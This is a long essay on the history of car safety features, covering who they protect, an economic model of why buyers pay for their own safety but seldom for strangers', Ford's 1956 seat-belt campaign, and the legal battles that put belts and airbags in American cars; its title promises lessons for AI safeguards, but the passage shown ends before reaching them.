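# Occupant and pedestrian protection in car safety history, and what it suggests for AI safeguards

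## Who does a car safety feature protect, and why does that matter?

Some car safety features protect the people inside the car, usually including whoever paid for it. Others protect people outside it, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Exhaust limits are part of this history too, because they protect anyone who breathes the air nearby. Carmakers came to advertise seat belts, airbags and good crash ratings, while pedestrian protection and cleaner exhaust came mostly through law. One explanation is that buyers will pay for their own safety but seldom for a stranger's. If that is right, it should also apply to other products, including safeguards on AI systems.

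### Sorting features by beneficiary

Seat belts and airbags protect a car's occupants. A belt holds its wearer in the seat and an airbag cushions the head and chest, but neither protects a pedestrian in front of the car.

Airbags also protect passengers who did not buy them, but many of these passengers are the buyer's family, and people readily pay to protect their family. Andersson and Lindberg (2009), in *Benevolence and the value of road safety*, analysed a 1998 postal survey in the Swedish city of Örebro, which asked people what they would pay each year for an imaginary device that removed all risk of death or severe injury in city traffic. Mothers were asked about a device for their child, and they valued it at two to three times what other respondents would pay for themselves. For a relative or friend outside the household, the figure was only 33 to 51 percent of what people would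 pay for themselves. The answers are hypothetical, but they make it reasonable to count family passengers with the buyer.

A softer bonnet protects pedestrians. The car's owner benefits only while on foot, from the softer bonnets on other people's cars. When a car hits a pedestrian, the head often strikes the bonnet, and if the engine sits close beneath, the metal has little room to bend. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, has proposed a test for this in *Pedestrian head protection*. Testers would simulate a head hitting the bonnet, and the car would have to keep a measure of head injury below a limit. The test would cover impacts at up to 25 mph, which account for about 70 percent of pedestrian injuries from vehicles.

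The catalytic converter, which turns some of the poisonous gases in exhaust into less harmful ones, is a similar case. Drivers breathe city air too, but one car adds so little pollution that its owner could never notice the difference its converter makes.

Brakes protect people both inside and outside the car. So does automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. According to the trade publication Automotive Dive, these systems brake for pedestrians as well as other vehicles, and NHTSA expects its rule requiring them to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. A buyer who wants AEB to avoid hitting a lorry also gets pedestrian detection. Such features will matter later in this report because they can benefit outsiders even if no buyer was thinking about outsiders.

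### Why the pedestrian has no say in the sale

In economics, a third party is someone who is affected by a product but neither bought it nor uses it. A cost or benefit that falls on third parties, and so does not enter the buyer's decision, is an externality. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024) use a textbook definition, under which the effect must be "direct, unintentional, and uncompensated". Their standard example is a factory whose smoke drifts over the people downwind. The harm a stiff bonnet does to a pedestrian also fits this definition, because it is direct, the driver does not mean to hit anyone, and nobody paid the pedestrian beforehand to accept the risk.

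The pedestrian differs from the driver in bearing a risk that is "uncompensated." EPA gives the case of a worker who takes a more dangerous job for a higher wage. If the worker knew the danger, the risk is not an externality, because the worker agreed to it and was paid for it. Someone who buys a cheaper car without airbags is in much the same position. Most of the argument over occupant protection is about whether such buyers know the danger. An unbelted driver's choice can also affect outsiders, who may pay part of the hospital bill through insurance or taxes.

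The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that an externality does not always call for a law, because the parties can sometimes bargain their way to a good result. A farm whose pesticide gets into its neighbours' wells might pay them to put up with it, or they might pay the farm to stop. According to the EPA, this requires clear rights, known damages, and bargaining that takes little time or money, which usually means few people. Car buyers and pedestrians meet almost none of these conditions. Millions of people buy cars each year, and none of them knows whom, if anyone, their car will hit.

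Where bargaining fails, courts can shift part of a pedestrian's loss to the driver by making drivers pay for the injuries they cause. But if drivers must insure against this liability, it would affect their choice of car only if insurers charged noticeably less for cars with softer bonnets. EPA names liability and compulsory insurance, along with providing information, as possible alternatives to direct regulation.

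Mandates and negotiated agreements are two of the three instruments governments have used on car safety. A mandate is a legal requirement that every product of a kind must meet before anyone may sell it. For example, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) recounts that Congress in 2021 directed the government to require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on all new passenger vehicles. A negotiated agreement is a promise that an industry makes to a government in place of a law. Before the AEB mandate, 20 manufacturers with more than 99 percent of US sales made such an agreement to fit AEB.

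Car safety ratings are scores from crash or braking tests, published so that buyers can compare cars. The United States and Europe each have a New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) that does this, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, runs its own tests. NHTSA has described its own work on automatic emergency braking (AEB) as creating "market push" and the outreach of private groups like the Institute as creating "market pull". Ratings don't require carmakers to build anything, so they can work only through market pull, which depends on buyers wanting what the ratings measure.

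### A model of the purchase

A little algebra shows where buying should succeed and where it should fail. Suppose a feature adds *c* to the price of a car. It is worth *b* to the buyer, counting everything it really does for them, and *t* to third parties. Buyers rarely know the full value of a safety feature, so let β be the share of *b* that they recognise. They may also care somewhat about strangers, so let α be the weight they put on *t*. A buyer's willingness to pay, meaning the most they would give for the feature, is then βb + αt, and they buy if

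βb + αt > c.

Society as a whole gains if

b + t > c.

The two conditions coincide when β and α both equal one. Otherwise a feature can be well worth having and still not sell.

A safety feature might cost $100 and cut the risk of one death by 1 in 50,000 over the life of the car. Economists value that reduction using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks. If 50,000 people would each pay $200 to remove a 1-in-50,000 risk of death, together they would spend $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The feature's benefit is therefore $200, twice its cost, and it ought to go into the car whoever it protects.

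Whether buyers will choose the feature depends on whom it protects. If it protects the buyer, it sells once β passes one half, because the buyer then recognises more than $100 of the $200. For a feature that protects a stranger to sell, α must pass one half, meaning the buyer must value a stranger's life at more than half of their own. The table adds two features that split the same $200 between buyer and stranger.

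| Who benefits | *b* | *t* | When a buyer pays $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer only | $200 | $0 | β above 1/2 |
| Mostly the buyer | $150 | $50 | β above 2/3, even if α is zero |
| Mostly strangers | $50 | $150 | α above 1/3, even if β is one |
| Strangers only | $0 | $200 | α above 1/2 |

Someone who cares nothing for strangers still gives them $50 worth of protection by buying the feature that mostly benefits the buyer. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) may work like this. When strangers receive most of the benefit, even a perfectly informed buyer will pay for a feature only if they care about protecting strangers.

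The $10 million is a round number. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, which raises the benefit to $284 and lowers the threshold from 50 to about 35 percent. The threshold is the cost divided by the benefit, and for real features it can be very low. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), NHTSA estimated that its AEB rule would cost $354 million a year, or around $23 a vehicle. That is about 7 percent of the benefit of saving 360 lives at $14.2 million each, not counting injuries prevented.

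The bonnet proposal costs even less relative to the value of the lives it would save. Reason's *The Feds Think They Can Save 67 Lives*, a hostile commentary, reports the official estimate as 67 lives for $48 million, about 5 percent of what the government's scale says those lives are worth. If the estimate is anywhere near right, a buyer would need to value a stranger only a twentieth as much as themselves to want the softer bonnet, and the Örebro respondents valued a friend at several times that. Buyers may therefore end up with a stiff bonnet because they cannot tell it from a soft one by looking and a dealer is unlikely to offer them the choice, rather than because they are callous.

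Society's condition deliberately leaves out α. It counts each person's safety once, at the value that person puts on it. *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety* (Jones-Lee, 1991) showed that, within a utilitarian framework, what people would pay for others' safety should be added in full only if they care about others' safety and nothing else in those others' lives. Someone who cares about a neighbour's whole welfare also minds what the neighbour has to pay. Andersson and Lindberg thought concern for safety alone was the most likely explanation of their survey results, though they could not rule out the alternatives. If they are right, *t* is somewhat too small here and the case for protecting strangers is somewhat stronger.

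### Two ways for a good feature not to sell

The model separates poor information (a low β) from indifference to strangers (a low α), and they call for different remedies.

Publicity and ratings can raise β, because the buyer already wants to survive a crash and needs only to learn that the feature helps. This seems to have happened with airbags. In *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, Mannering and Winston (1995) found that carmakers offered airbags because consumers would pay for them, and that consumers became more willing to pay as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. They also doubted that official safety campaigns do much good. *Car crashes perceived vulnerability and willingness to pay for crash protection*, an older survey of 1,017 new-car buyers, found no link between what buyers would pay and how vulnerable they felt. The kind of information therefore probably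 matters, and showing people that the device works may do more than telling them that they might crash.

Information does much less to raise α. A buyer who would count a stranger's safety at 60 percent of their own, but knows of only half the danger, behaves as if α were 0.3. Better information could bring that up to 0.6, but no higher. Even a perfect pedestrian score would not sway a buyer who puts no weight on strangers' safety. In *Regulating the Pedestrian Safety Crisis*, Shill makes this argument about large American vehicles, which are deadlier to the people they strike. Shill writes that carmakers do not disclose the danger, and that even if they did, individual buyers would lack the incentive to take it into account. Shill compares the danger to pollution and calls it a classic case for regulation.

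### The claim and its main rival

Together, these arguments lead to the claim under test, that markets supply protection for buyers but protection for third parties needs law. "Law" here means a mandate or the credible threat of one. Government crash ratings don't count as law because they inform buyers, so a feature that spreads because of them counts as a success for buyers' demand.

The main rival reading, which has good evidence behind it, is that both kinds of protection needed law. Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, started from the fact that seat belts were highly effective but fewer than 20 percent of occupants used them. Fastening a belt takes a few seconds, so *c* was close to zero, while *b* was a good chance of surviving a crash, yet most people did not bother. If β can be that low for a device already in the car, it is hard to trust buyers to pay extra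 for one. Arnould and Grabowski's cost-benefit analysis strongly favoured replacing manual belts with automatic ones, though the results for airbags were much more mixed. CBS News' *Auto safety gear*, written when AEB was still a voluntary commitment, suggested that making safety features standard might be the only sure way to spread them.

The two papers can both be right, because buckling a belt is not quite the same decision as buying one, and Mannering and Winston studied a different device fourteen years later. A middle position is that law sped up protection for occupants but was indispensable only for protecting people outside the car.

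The dates when safety features spread can help us choose between these readings. If the claim is right, belts and airbags should have spread before any mandate, or gone well beyond what it required, once buyers could see what they were getting. Pedestrian protection should have stayed rare without a law, however much anyone published about it. If the rival reading is right, occupant protection should also have stalled until governments required it. The earliest test usually cited is Ford's 1956 campaign to sell cars on their safety, when no federal law required seat belts.

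## Did buyers refuse safety when Ford advertised it in 1956?

Seat belts had already failed with buyers before Ford advertised them. In 1949 Nash, a small American carmaker, fitted belts to 40,000 cars, and a year later found only about 1,000 in use. George Romney of American Motors, which had grown out of Nash, told Congress in 1957 that customers had wanted dealers to remove the belts. By then Ford had also run a safety campaign and dropped it within months. Carmakers concluded from the two cases that "safety doesn't sell".

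*Seat Belts*, Ronan's 1979 study for the US Department of Transportation, reviewed both cases and concluded that safety had sold well. Ronan's figures support a more mixed conclusion. Most of Ford's buyers did not buy belts, but a sizeable minority paid extra for them, nearly half paid for padding, and the campaign probably did not reduce Ford's sales.

### What buyers thought a belt would do

Nash's belts are weak evidence about demand, because Nash hardly told anyone what they were for. *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed* (Gringhuis, 1969), a thesis on car advertising, reports that Nash sold the belts as part of its reclining seats. One billboard showed a grandmotherly woman asleep with a belt holding her in place. The belts sat out of sight under the seat, and some owners did not know they had them.

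Many people who did know about belts thought them dangerous. They believed that a passenger was safer being thrown clear of the wreck, and that a belt would trap its wearer in a burning or sinking car. Ronan reports that a Cornell University project on crash injuries had found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Only 0.2 percent of injury-causing accidents led to a fire, and 0.3 percent put the car under water. But a driver who expected the belt to kill them saw no benefit in it, so for that driver β, the share of the benefit that buyers recognise, was zero or negative.

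Buyers had better grounds for some of their other complaints. In 1956 Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, bought 39 brands of seat belt, and every one stained the test fabric at least slightly. More seriously, 26 of the 39 failed minimum performance standards. Buckles broke and stitching tore, and the failures included belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options. Buyers could not tell a strong belt from a weak one by looking, so some reluctance was sensible.

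General Motors, the largest carmaker, encouraged the doubts. It refused to help pay for Cornell's research, although Ford and Chrysler together gave $600,000 between 1955 and 1957. GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired an industry committee that in 1955 judged it unethical to recommend belts until someone had proved that they helped. The committee's evidence included an experiment at Ohio State University in which researchers strapped window-washers' belts across the stomachs of drugged dogs and dropped the dogs in a cage. Ford and Chrysler rejected the findings, and the industry never published the report.

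General Motors held that preventing accidents was a job for drivers, police and road builders. Ronan quotes one critic who said the company also feared that anything that made driving seem less fun would hurt business.

### Ford's Lifeguard package

Ford had been studying crash injuries since 1951. In 1955 it compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 that did not, matching them by make, weight, age, and the type and speed of the accident. The cars with belts did about 60 percent better on injuries of any degree. The sample was small, but Cornell later found the same 60 percent benefit from belts in its studies of crashes involving 1956 Fords.

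Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, made this research the basis of a package called Lifeguard Design for the 1956 models. Everything in it protected the people inside the car.

| Feature | Purpose | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger door latches | Keep the doors shut in a crash | Standard |
| Steering wheel with a recessed hub | Give way slowly under the driver's chest | Standard |
| Mirror with plastic backing | Reduce flying glass | Standard |
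| Padding on dashboard and sun visors | Cushion the head | Optional, $16 |
| Lap belts | Hold people in their seats | Optional, about $9 each |

Curbside Classic, a car history site, gives the $9 price for each seat. Ronan says a pair of front belts cost about $30 installed, which matches two belts at $9 each plus Ford's $12 fitting charge. *Ford Pioneers Auto Safety*, a company history, says Ford sold the options below cost, while Ronan says Ford supplied them at cost. Either way, buyers got a favourable price.

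Ford could have made seat belts standard, but most people did not yet want them. Putting five belts, at $5 each, in the more than 1.5 million cars it expected to sell would have cost over $37.5 million.

Ford spent heavily on promoting safety to buyers. It raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to $21.8 million and set aside a third of that, about $7.3 million, for safety. On live television, a crane lifted a car by a seat belt. Dealers received brochures that showed crashed Fords beside crashed Chevrolets. Curbside Classic points out that the seat belt brochure was gentler, emphasizing peace of mind and not sliding across the bench seat in a turn.

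A national survey a month after the launch found that almost 60 percent of car owners understood what the safety package was for and connected it with Ford. Lack of awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the low belt sales that followed.

### How many buyers paid for it

In November 1956 Ford announced that 45 percent of its 1956 cars had the padding and that one buyer in seven had ordered belts. Ronan cites a lower figure for belts, 11.2 percent of cars, from a Harvard dissertation. The two counts may have treated dealer-fitted belts differently, but Ronan does not explain the gap. By the lower figure, about 164,000 Fords had belts.

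Ford compared this with other options in their first year, when only 4 percent of buyers ordered power steering, 6 percent tinted glass and 25 percent an automatic transmission. The comparison makes demand for belts look stronger than it was, since a belt cost far less than a transmission. On the other hand, shortages may have held belt sales down. McNamara told a congressional subcommittee that buckle makers had previously supplied aircraft and were used to orders of about 50 a month, but Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day. Dealers could not get enough stock. McNamara had a campaign to defend, but he probably did not invent the buckle shortage in testimony to Congress.

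Padding outsold belts by at least three to one. It cost about half as much as a fitted pair of belts, and the driver never had to fasten it or worry about getting out of it.

McNamara also released a questionnaire in which 14 percent of Ford's 1956 buyers named safety as their most important reason for choosing the car. One buyer in seven, also about 14 percent, ordered belts, so the two figures are easy to confuse. *The Greatest Show of Love* (University of Illinois Archives, 2022) gives 14 percent as the share of buyers who opted for the Lifeguard package, although three of the package's five features came with every car.

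Interviews like these probably overstate interest in safety. At the Chicago car show, 31 percent of people who said they would like to buy a Ford gave safety as their main reason. John Crawford, an advertising man who was there to see what interested visitors, told Gringhuis that he had watched them kick tyres and admire the styling and had heard almost nothing about safety. Researchers in white coats then asked visitors in the lobby what mattered most about the new cars, and after some thought the visitors mentioned the safety features. This is one man's memory eleven years later. Still, belt orders are better evidence than interview answers, because buyers had to pay for the belts.

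The claim that only 2 percent of Ford's buyers took belts also circulates, but it is much lower than the other figures and cannot be reconciled with them. Two percent of the Ford Division's 1,468,730 customers is about 29,000, and at 1,000 buckles a day Ford could have given each of them two belts in about two months. The claim may be a misremembered figure from Nash, where 1,000 belts in use out of 40,000 cars comes to 2.5 percent. Nothing proves this link, and Nash was counting people who used belts already in their cars, not people who ordered them.

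### Did the campaign hurt Ford's sales?

Ford sold 1.67 million cars in 1956. Its factory sales of cars fell 25.5 percent that year, slightly less than the whole industry's, which fell 26.6 percent. Its share of new registrations, counting Mercury and Lincoln, rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent. Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, a history written for the Federal Highway Administration, nonetheless repeats the usual story that the 1956 model "didn't sell".

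The Ford brand's market share rose from 21.9 to 23.1 percent, but Chevrolet's rose much more, from 22.8 to 26.3 percent. Gringhuis argues that this is the comparison that matters, because the two cars were close in price and prestige. But General Motors' total share did not change. Chevrolet gained roughly what Buick, Oldsmobile and Pontiac lost, so on balance its gain came from these sister brands and not from Ford.

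Even Ford's small rise in share may not be real. According to The Detroit Bureau, Chevrolet had its dealers register all their unsold cars just before the end of 1955, which would have understated Ford's share in 1955 and overstated it in 1956. Based on the registration totals Ronan gives, about 95,000 cars registered early would account for the whole increase. In a 1966 research memo quoted by Gringhuis, Ford counted by model year instead and found its share unchanged.

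Some Ford officials believed that the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than they expected in such a year. Ronan repeats the estimate without saying how they reached it, and it would mean that safety advertising brought in more than a tenth of Ford's sales. The market shares show neither an effect that large nor buyers being driven away by talk of crashes. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, similarly concludes that sales didn't collapse and that most buyers ignored the message.

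### Why Ford dropped it

Ford's position was strong until late December 1955, when General Motors began to pull ahead. In late January Ford's top managers told the public relations department to play down safety. New advertisements without the safety theme appeared in March, and by late summer Ford was advertising styling and horsepower. It kept selling the safety features, at least through the 1959 models.

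Ford's executives blamed weak sales, and the timing is consistent with that. But in January they knew only that Chevrolet was outselling Ford. They could not tell whether safety advertising was the reason, and managers losing to a rival may well copy the rival's advertising without finding out.

Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the industry in 1965, blamed General Motors. He wrote that one of its executives, with the approval of the company's president, telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object to the campaign, and that others appealed to senior Ford men who had once worked at General Motors. This would fit with General Motors' earlier attempt to keep the whole industry from endorsing belts. Ronan says General Motors succeeded in stopping the campaign, but cites only Nader for the telephone call. The call also came in the same month as Chevrolet's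 surge, so we can't tell from the timing whether Ford was responding to pressure or to poor sales.

Chevrolet had also substantially restyled its 1956 models, while Ford had barely changed its own. *Engineering Ethics*, a textbook, credits Chevrolet's success to the new design and a more powerful V-8 engine. The design is the more convincing explanation, because Ford's cars were not short of power. By the figures Ronan reproduces, Ford's strongest standard engine went from 162 to 200 horsepower that year, while Chevrolet's went from 162 to 170, or 205 with an optional upgrade. Ford had also never stopped advertising power. Styling and performance each took up about as much of its campaign as safety did.

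In 1957 Ford regained its styling advantage and outsold Chevrolet by more than a percentage point. In its memo, Ford treats this as proof that styling had been the problem. It may have been, but Ford had also stopped advertising safety by then, so a sceptic could cite the same result as evidence that the safety campaign had hurt sales.

Chevrolet probably pulled ahead of Ford in sales because of styling, and that lead probably led Ford to back away from advertising safety. Many of Ford's older executives already believed that mentioning accidents hurt sales, so they would have been receptive to a call from General Motors. But the evidence for the call is too thin to treat it as the main cause of Ford's retreat.

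### What one model year can tell us

Only sales of the optional features measure demand, because every buyer got the others. Ford had no comparison group of similar buyers who saw no safety advertising, so the nearest substitute is everyone else who bought a new car that year. Ronan estimates that 5 to 7 percent of all buyers took belts. Excluding the Ford Division's customers lowers that to between 3 and 6 percent, so the division's customers took belts at two to four times the rate of other buyers.

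Chevrolet also offered belts and padding in 1956 but promoted them little, as Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* notes. Ford's advertising may explain only part of the difference, because some of it may reflect Ford's low prices or safety-minded people choosing a Ford in the first place.

Ford's campaign influenced its largest competitor more than years of appeals from doctors had. General Motors had said that it would not offer seat belts, but by late autumn 1955 it was offering them. It also began to advertise safety in a limited way, with Chevrolet promising horsepower that would "zoom you out ahead with extra seconds of safety".

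We can only guess how far belts would have spread if Ford had kept going. Ronan blames Ford's retreat for a ten-year delay in adopting belts and for 200,000 unnecessary deaths. That figure is ten times Ford's estimate that belts in general use would save 20,000 lives a year. It would hold only if one more push from Ford had put belts into every car at once, including old ones, and people had worn them. At the rate of use that Arnould and Grabowski cited, under 20 percent, even belts in every car would have saved closer to 4,000 lives a year.

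Ford was also advertising safety under the threat of regulation, so the case is not a clean example of a market working without law. In 1955, as Time reported, Illinois passed the first US law requiring new cars to have anchor points for seat belts, and by December Congress was considering a seat belt bill. McNamara won over reluctant colleagues partly by warning that the government would soon act on safety if carmakers did not. Congress passed the Safety Act in 1966.

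## Did law or demand put seat belts and airbags in every car?

Law did more than consumer demand to put both devices into American cars. Carmakers made front seat belts standard in 1964, after states had begun to legislate. Airbags reached the mass market only when a federal rule required some form of automatic protection, but buyers' preferences helped airbags prevail over the cheaper automatic belts that the rule also allowed.

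*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) traces this history through hearings, company surveys and White House papers. Albaum had been an officer of an insurer that campaigned for airbags and does not claim to be neutral, so the carmakers' arguments deserve some extra care.

### How belts became standard

In 1959 Volvo began fitting three-point belts, which held both the lap and the chest. American carmakers went on selling lap belts as an option. In 1961, responding to a New York law, they announced that all 1962 models would have anchor points for belts. Soon afterwards they said that front lap belts would be standard from January 1964. Building different cars for different states was awkward, so a law in one large state could change what the whole industry built. Albaum calls the New York law "the final nudge", which allows for other influences, such as the doctors who had been asking for belts since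 the early 1950s.

Federal law came next. Road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966, and the Senate held hearings on them in 1965. Senator Robert Kennedy asked the heads of General Motors how much they had spent on safety research the year before. They said $1.2 million, against profits of $1.7 billion, though the company later insisted the research figure should have been $193 million.

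Ralph Nader, who had helped to prepare the hearings, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* late that year. The book drew on the idea that injuries come from a "second collision", in which the occupant hits the inside of the car after the car hits something else. Engineers could soften this second collision without changing how anybody drove. General Motors then hired private detectives to look into Nader's life, and its president had to apologise to him at a Senate hearing. Both houses passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966.

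Congress mostly blamed the industry for neglecting safety, but the Senate committee also argued that the market had failed because the buyer was "incapable of evaluating the comparative safety of competing model cars". In the model, this is a low β. The case for the Act was therefore mainly about protecting buyers and did not depend on their indifference to strangers.

The Act required the government to set standards for how a car must perform and to leave the design to the manufacturer. The first seat belt standard, FMVSS 208, nonetheless specified the design, requiring lap and shoulder belts for the outer front seats and lap belts everywhere else. William Haddon, the doctor who ran the new safety agency (soon renamed NHTSA), said that nobody yet knew enough to write a performance standard for seat belts.

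Carmakers resisted the shoulder belt. In August 1967 General Motors showed the agency crash films in which unbelted rear passengers flew forward and hit the heads of people in front who were held upright by shoulder belts. Haddon asked for evidence from real roads, and Volvo supplied a study of 28,000 Swedish crashes. Nobody wearing Volvo's belts had died in a crash below 60 mph, while unbelted people had died at speeds as low as 12 mph. Cautious drivers may have been more likely to buckle up, which would make the belts look more effective than they were, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

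The same study found that only about a quarter of the drivers had been wearing their belts.

### Getting people to wear them

Americans were no keener to wear belts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) observed more than 4,000 drivers of recent cars and found 16 percent wearing lap belts in large metropolitan areas and 9 percent in small cities. Yet many Americans had evidently wanted cars to have belts. In a 1965 Gallup poll, 55 percent wanted a law requiring them in new cars and only 15 percent opposed one.

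Persuasion did little to raise seat belt use. In 1972 IIHS ran an experiment with 13,000 cable television subscribers in one city. Half saw seat belt messages in prime time, as often as a major advertising campaign would run, and the other half saw none. Belt use did not differ significantly between the groups. A warning light and one-minute buzzer did scarcely better, with 18 percent of drivers belted in cars that had them and 16 percent in cars that didn't.

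The ignition interlock was much more forceful, because it kept the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. It came about as a way to postpone airbags. In March 1971 NHTSA had ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part, from August 1973. The next month Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford visited President Nixon, and Iacocca complained about the cost of airbags. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon told him to have the rule stopped, and a White House memo from August 1971 supports his account. By October the government had proposed a two-year delay, during which carmakers could fit interlocks instead. Albaum found no direct evidence that the White House suggested the interlock.

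The interlock raised belt use. IIHS found 44 percent of drivers in interlock cars wearing both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8 percent in cars with the buzzer and light. But owners hated it. Some cars would not start for no good reason, and many people had the device disconnected. NHTSA received more than 400 letters about it in the first weeks of the 1974 model year, and over 98 percent were hostile. In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to ban the requirement, and President Ford signed the ban in October. Congress also gave itself a chance to veto any future rule that required something other than seat belts.

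Other countries required belt use instead of changes to the car. The Australian state of Victoria passed a law in December 1970 that fined people for not wearing belts. Use rose to 75 percent in metropolitan areas and 64 percent in the countryside, and deaths among car occupants fell by 24 and 13 percent respectively. In Ontario, which brought in a similar law in 1976, IIHS found that driver belt use rose from 23 to 75 percent in two months and then fell to 51 percent by June.

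American carmakers supported laws requiring people to wear seat belts, partly because these laws put the burden on drivers. They also had a good economic argument. In 1976 the Department of Transportation estimated that lap and shoulder belts worn by 70 percent of people would save about as many lives as front airbags combined with lap belts worn by 20 percent. The belts cost $60 a car and the airbags $190. But the states would not pass the laws. At least twelve legislatures had considered one by 1972 and twenty considered one in 1974, but only Puerto Rico had passed one. Later in the decade, governors still told NHTSA that they saw no prospect of passing one.

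Airbags were therefore worth their extra cost mainly because so many people refused to take the easy step of buckling a seat belt. Arnould and Grabowski examined the same market failure. Grabowski told NHTSA in 1981 that a rule requiring automatic belts would pay off even if people wore them only 15 to 20 percent more than manual ones. In Arnould and Grabowski's analysis, airbags had essentially no net benefit because they cost so much.

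### General Motors builds 10,000 airbags

An airbag has to detect a crash and fill within about 40 milliseconds, before the occupant hits the inside of the car. Inventors had been patenting versions since 1952, but serious development began in the mid-1960s, when the parts supplier Eaton, Yale and Towne worked on it with Ford. Eaton showed the device to Haddon's agency in 1968, and he was enthusiastic. He compared automatic protection to pasteurising milk, which makes everyone safer without their having to remember anything.

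General Motors also had an airbag enthusiast in its president, Edward Cole, who disliked seat belts. In 1970 the company told the government that all its cars would have airbags by 1975. It planned to build 100,000 airbag cars in the 1974 model year and a million in the next. But in June 1973 Cole paused these plans, saying that NHTSA had not yet chosen the crash-test dummy for its standard. NHTSA soon adopted a dummy that General Motors had helped to develop, and the company then promised 50,000 airbag cars for 1974 and 100,000 for 1975. It sold 10,243 over three model years and then stopped selling them.

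General Motors saw this as a market test that airbags had failed, and in 1975 it surveyed 475 buyers of full-size Oldsmobiles to find out why. About two-thirds were at least somewhat aware of the airbag option, 11 percent had considered it and 3 percent had bought it. Only 1 percent said they would have a great deal of interest in airbags at $300, but about a third said so at $100.

The test was a poor one, though. The company offered airbags only on large cars, just as the oil crisis was destroying demand for those. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried to buy a car with airbags in 1976 met resistance, and the paper's survey found dealers talking customers out of them. Cole, by then retired, told the reporter that the company had not tried to create a desire for airbags. A later president, E. M. Estes, admitted on television that General Motors "didn't really push" them. However, consultants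 who studied the episode for NHTSA found no lack of commitment at General Motors itself. They blamed unenthusiastic dealers and customers' worries that the company's market research had missed.

People's stated preferences depended heavily on how researchers asked. Chrysler showed 270 couples a list with many disadvantages of airbags and few of belts, and 84 percent preferred belts. General Motors showed people films of airbags and automatic belts in action, and about half preferred airbags. In another General Motors study in 1979, 70 percent of large-car owners chose a $360 airbag over automatic belts costing $80 to $150. None of these people had to pay, so sales are better evidence, but the 1979 study offered the same choice that buyers would face a decade later.

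The threat of regulation explains the carmakers' plans better than these surveys do. A 1982 background paper, *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, found that carmakers had made each offer to introduce passive restraints in response to a proposed rule. They cut their plans back whenever the government delayed or weakened the rule. Suppliers behaved similarly. By 1975 they had all stopped production work, and Allied Chemical said it would not produce on any meaningful scale without a federal mandate.

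Cole came to agree, writing to Haddon in January 1977 that without a mandate passive restraints would not even get "to first base" and that another trial would prove nothing. Gerald Ford's outgoing administration had just arranged such a trial, in which General Motors would have capacity for 300,000 airbag cars and Ford Motor Company would build 140,000. The agreements let the companies withdraw if the government proposed a new rule, which the Carter administration did within months.

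### The rule that would not die

Carter's rule required passive restraints in large cars from September 1981 and in smaller ones later. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, which closed around people as they got in. Almost all chose belts, which were cheaper. General Motors cancelled its airbag plans for the 1982 models in June 1980, and Ford dropped its own in February 1981, when the new Reagan administration was proposing to delay the rule.

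In October 1981 NHTSA's new head, Raymond Peck, rescinded the rule. He argued that carmakers would comply by fitting automatic belts in 99 percent of cars, that owners could detach most of these belts, and that nobody could say how many would. The rule might therefore cost buyers $1 billion a year with very little safety benefit.

The best evidence about automatic belts came from the Volkswagen Rabbit, a small car sold with either automatic or manual belts. Rabbits with automatic belts had 51 percent fewer deaths per car than those with manual belts, even though an estimated 22 percent of owners had disconnected the automatic ones. But *Passive Restraint Systems* pointed out that Rabbit owners were unusually willing to wear belts, and that their automatic belts came with an interlock that the government could no longer require. Peck was right that the Rabbit might not be typical, but that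 did not justify dropping the whole rule.

State Farm, a large insurer, sued the government over the decision. In June 1982 a federal appeals court found it "arbitrary and illogical". The court said NHTSA had no evidence that belt use would not rise, and had not seriously considered the obvious alternatives of requiring airbags or belts that people could not detach.

The Supreme Court also ruled against the government in 1983. It found the rescission "arbitrary and capricious" because the government had failed to consider an airbag requirement, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004). The Court said the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost".

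This ruling concerned how an agency must justify a change of policy, and it did not itself put an airbag in any car. In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, issued a new rule requiring passive restraints in 10 percent of each company's cars for the 1987 model year, 25 percent for 1988, 40 percent for 1989 and all of them for 1990. Automatic belts still qualified, but a car with airbags counted as one and a half cars towards the quota.

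Dole also provided that the rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt-use laws by April 1989. This gave carmakers a strong reason to campaign for such laws, but the requirement survived. Dole declined to mandate airbags outright, partly because she feared a backlash like the one against the interlock.

### Airbags overtake the rule

Mercedes-Benz moved first, announcing in January 1983, while the rule was still in the courts, that it would sell airbags in the United States. It had been preparing to put them in all its 1982 American models but paused when the Reagan administration proposed delaying the rule. It had already sold more than 1,100 cars with airbags in Europe. This is the clearest case of a carmaker offering airbags without a rule in force, although the mandate had shaped its American plans.

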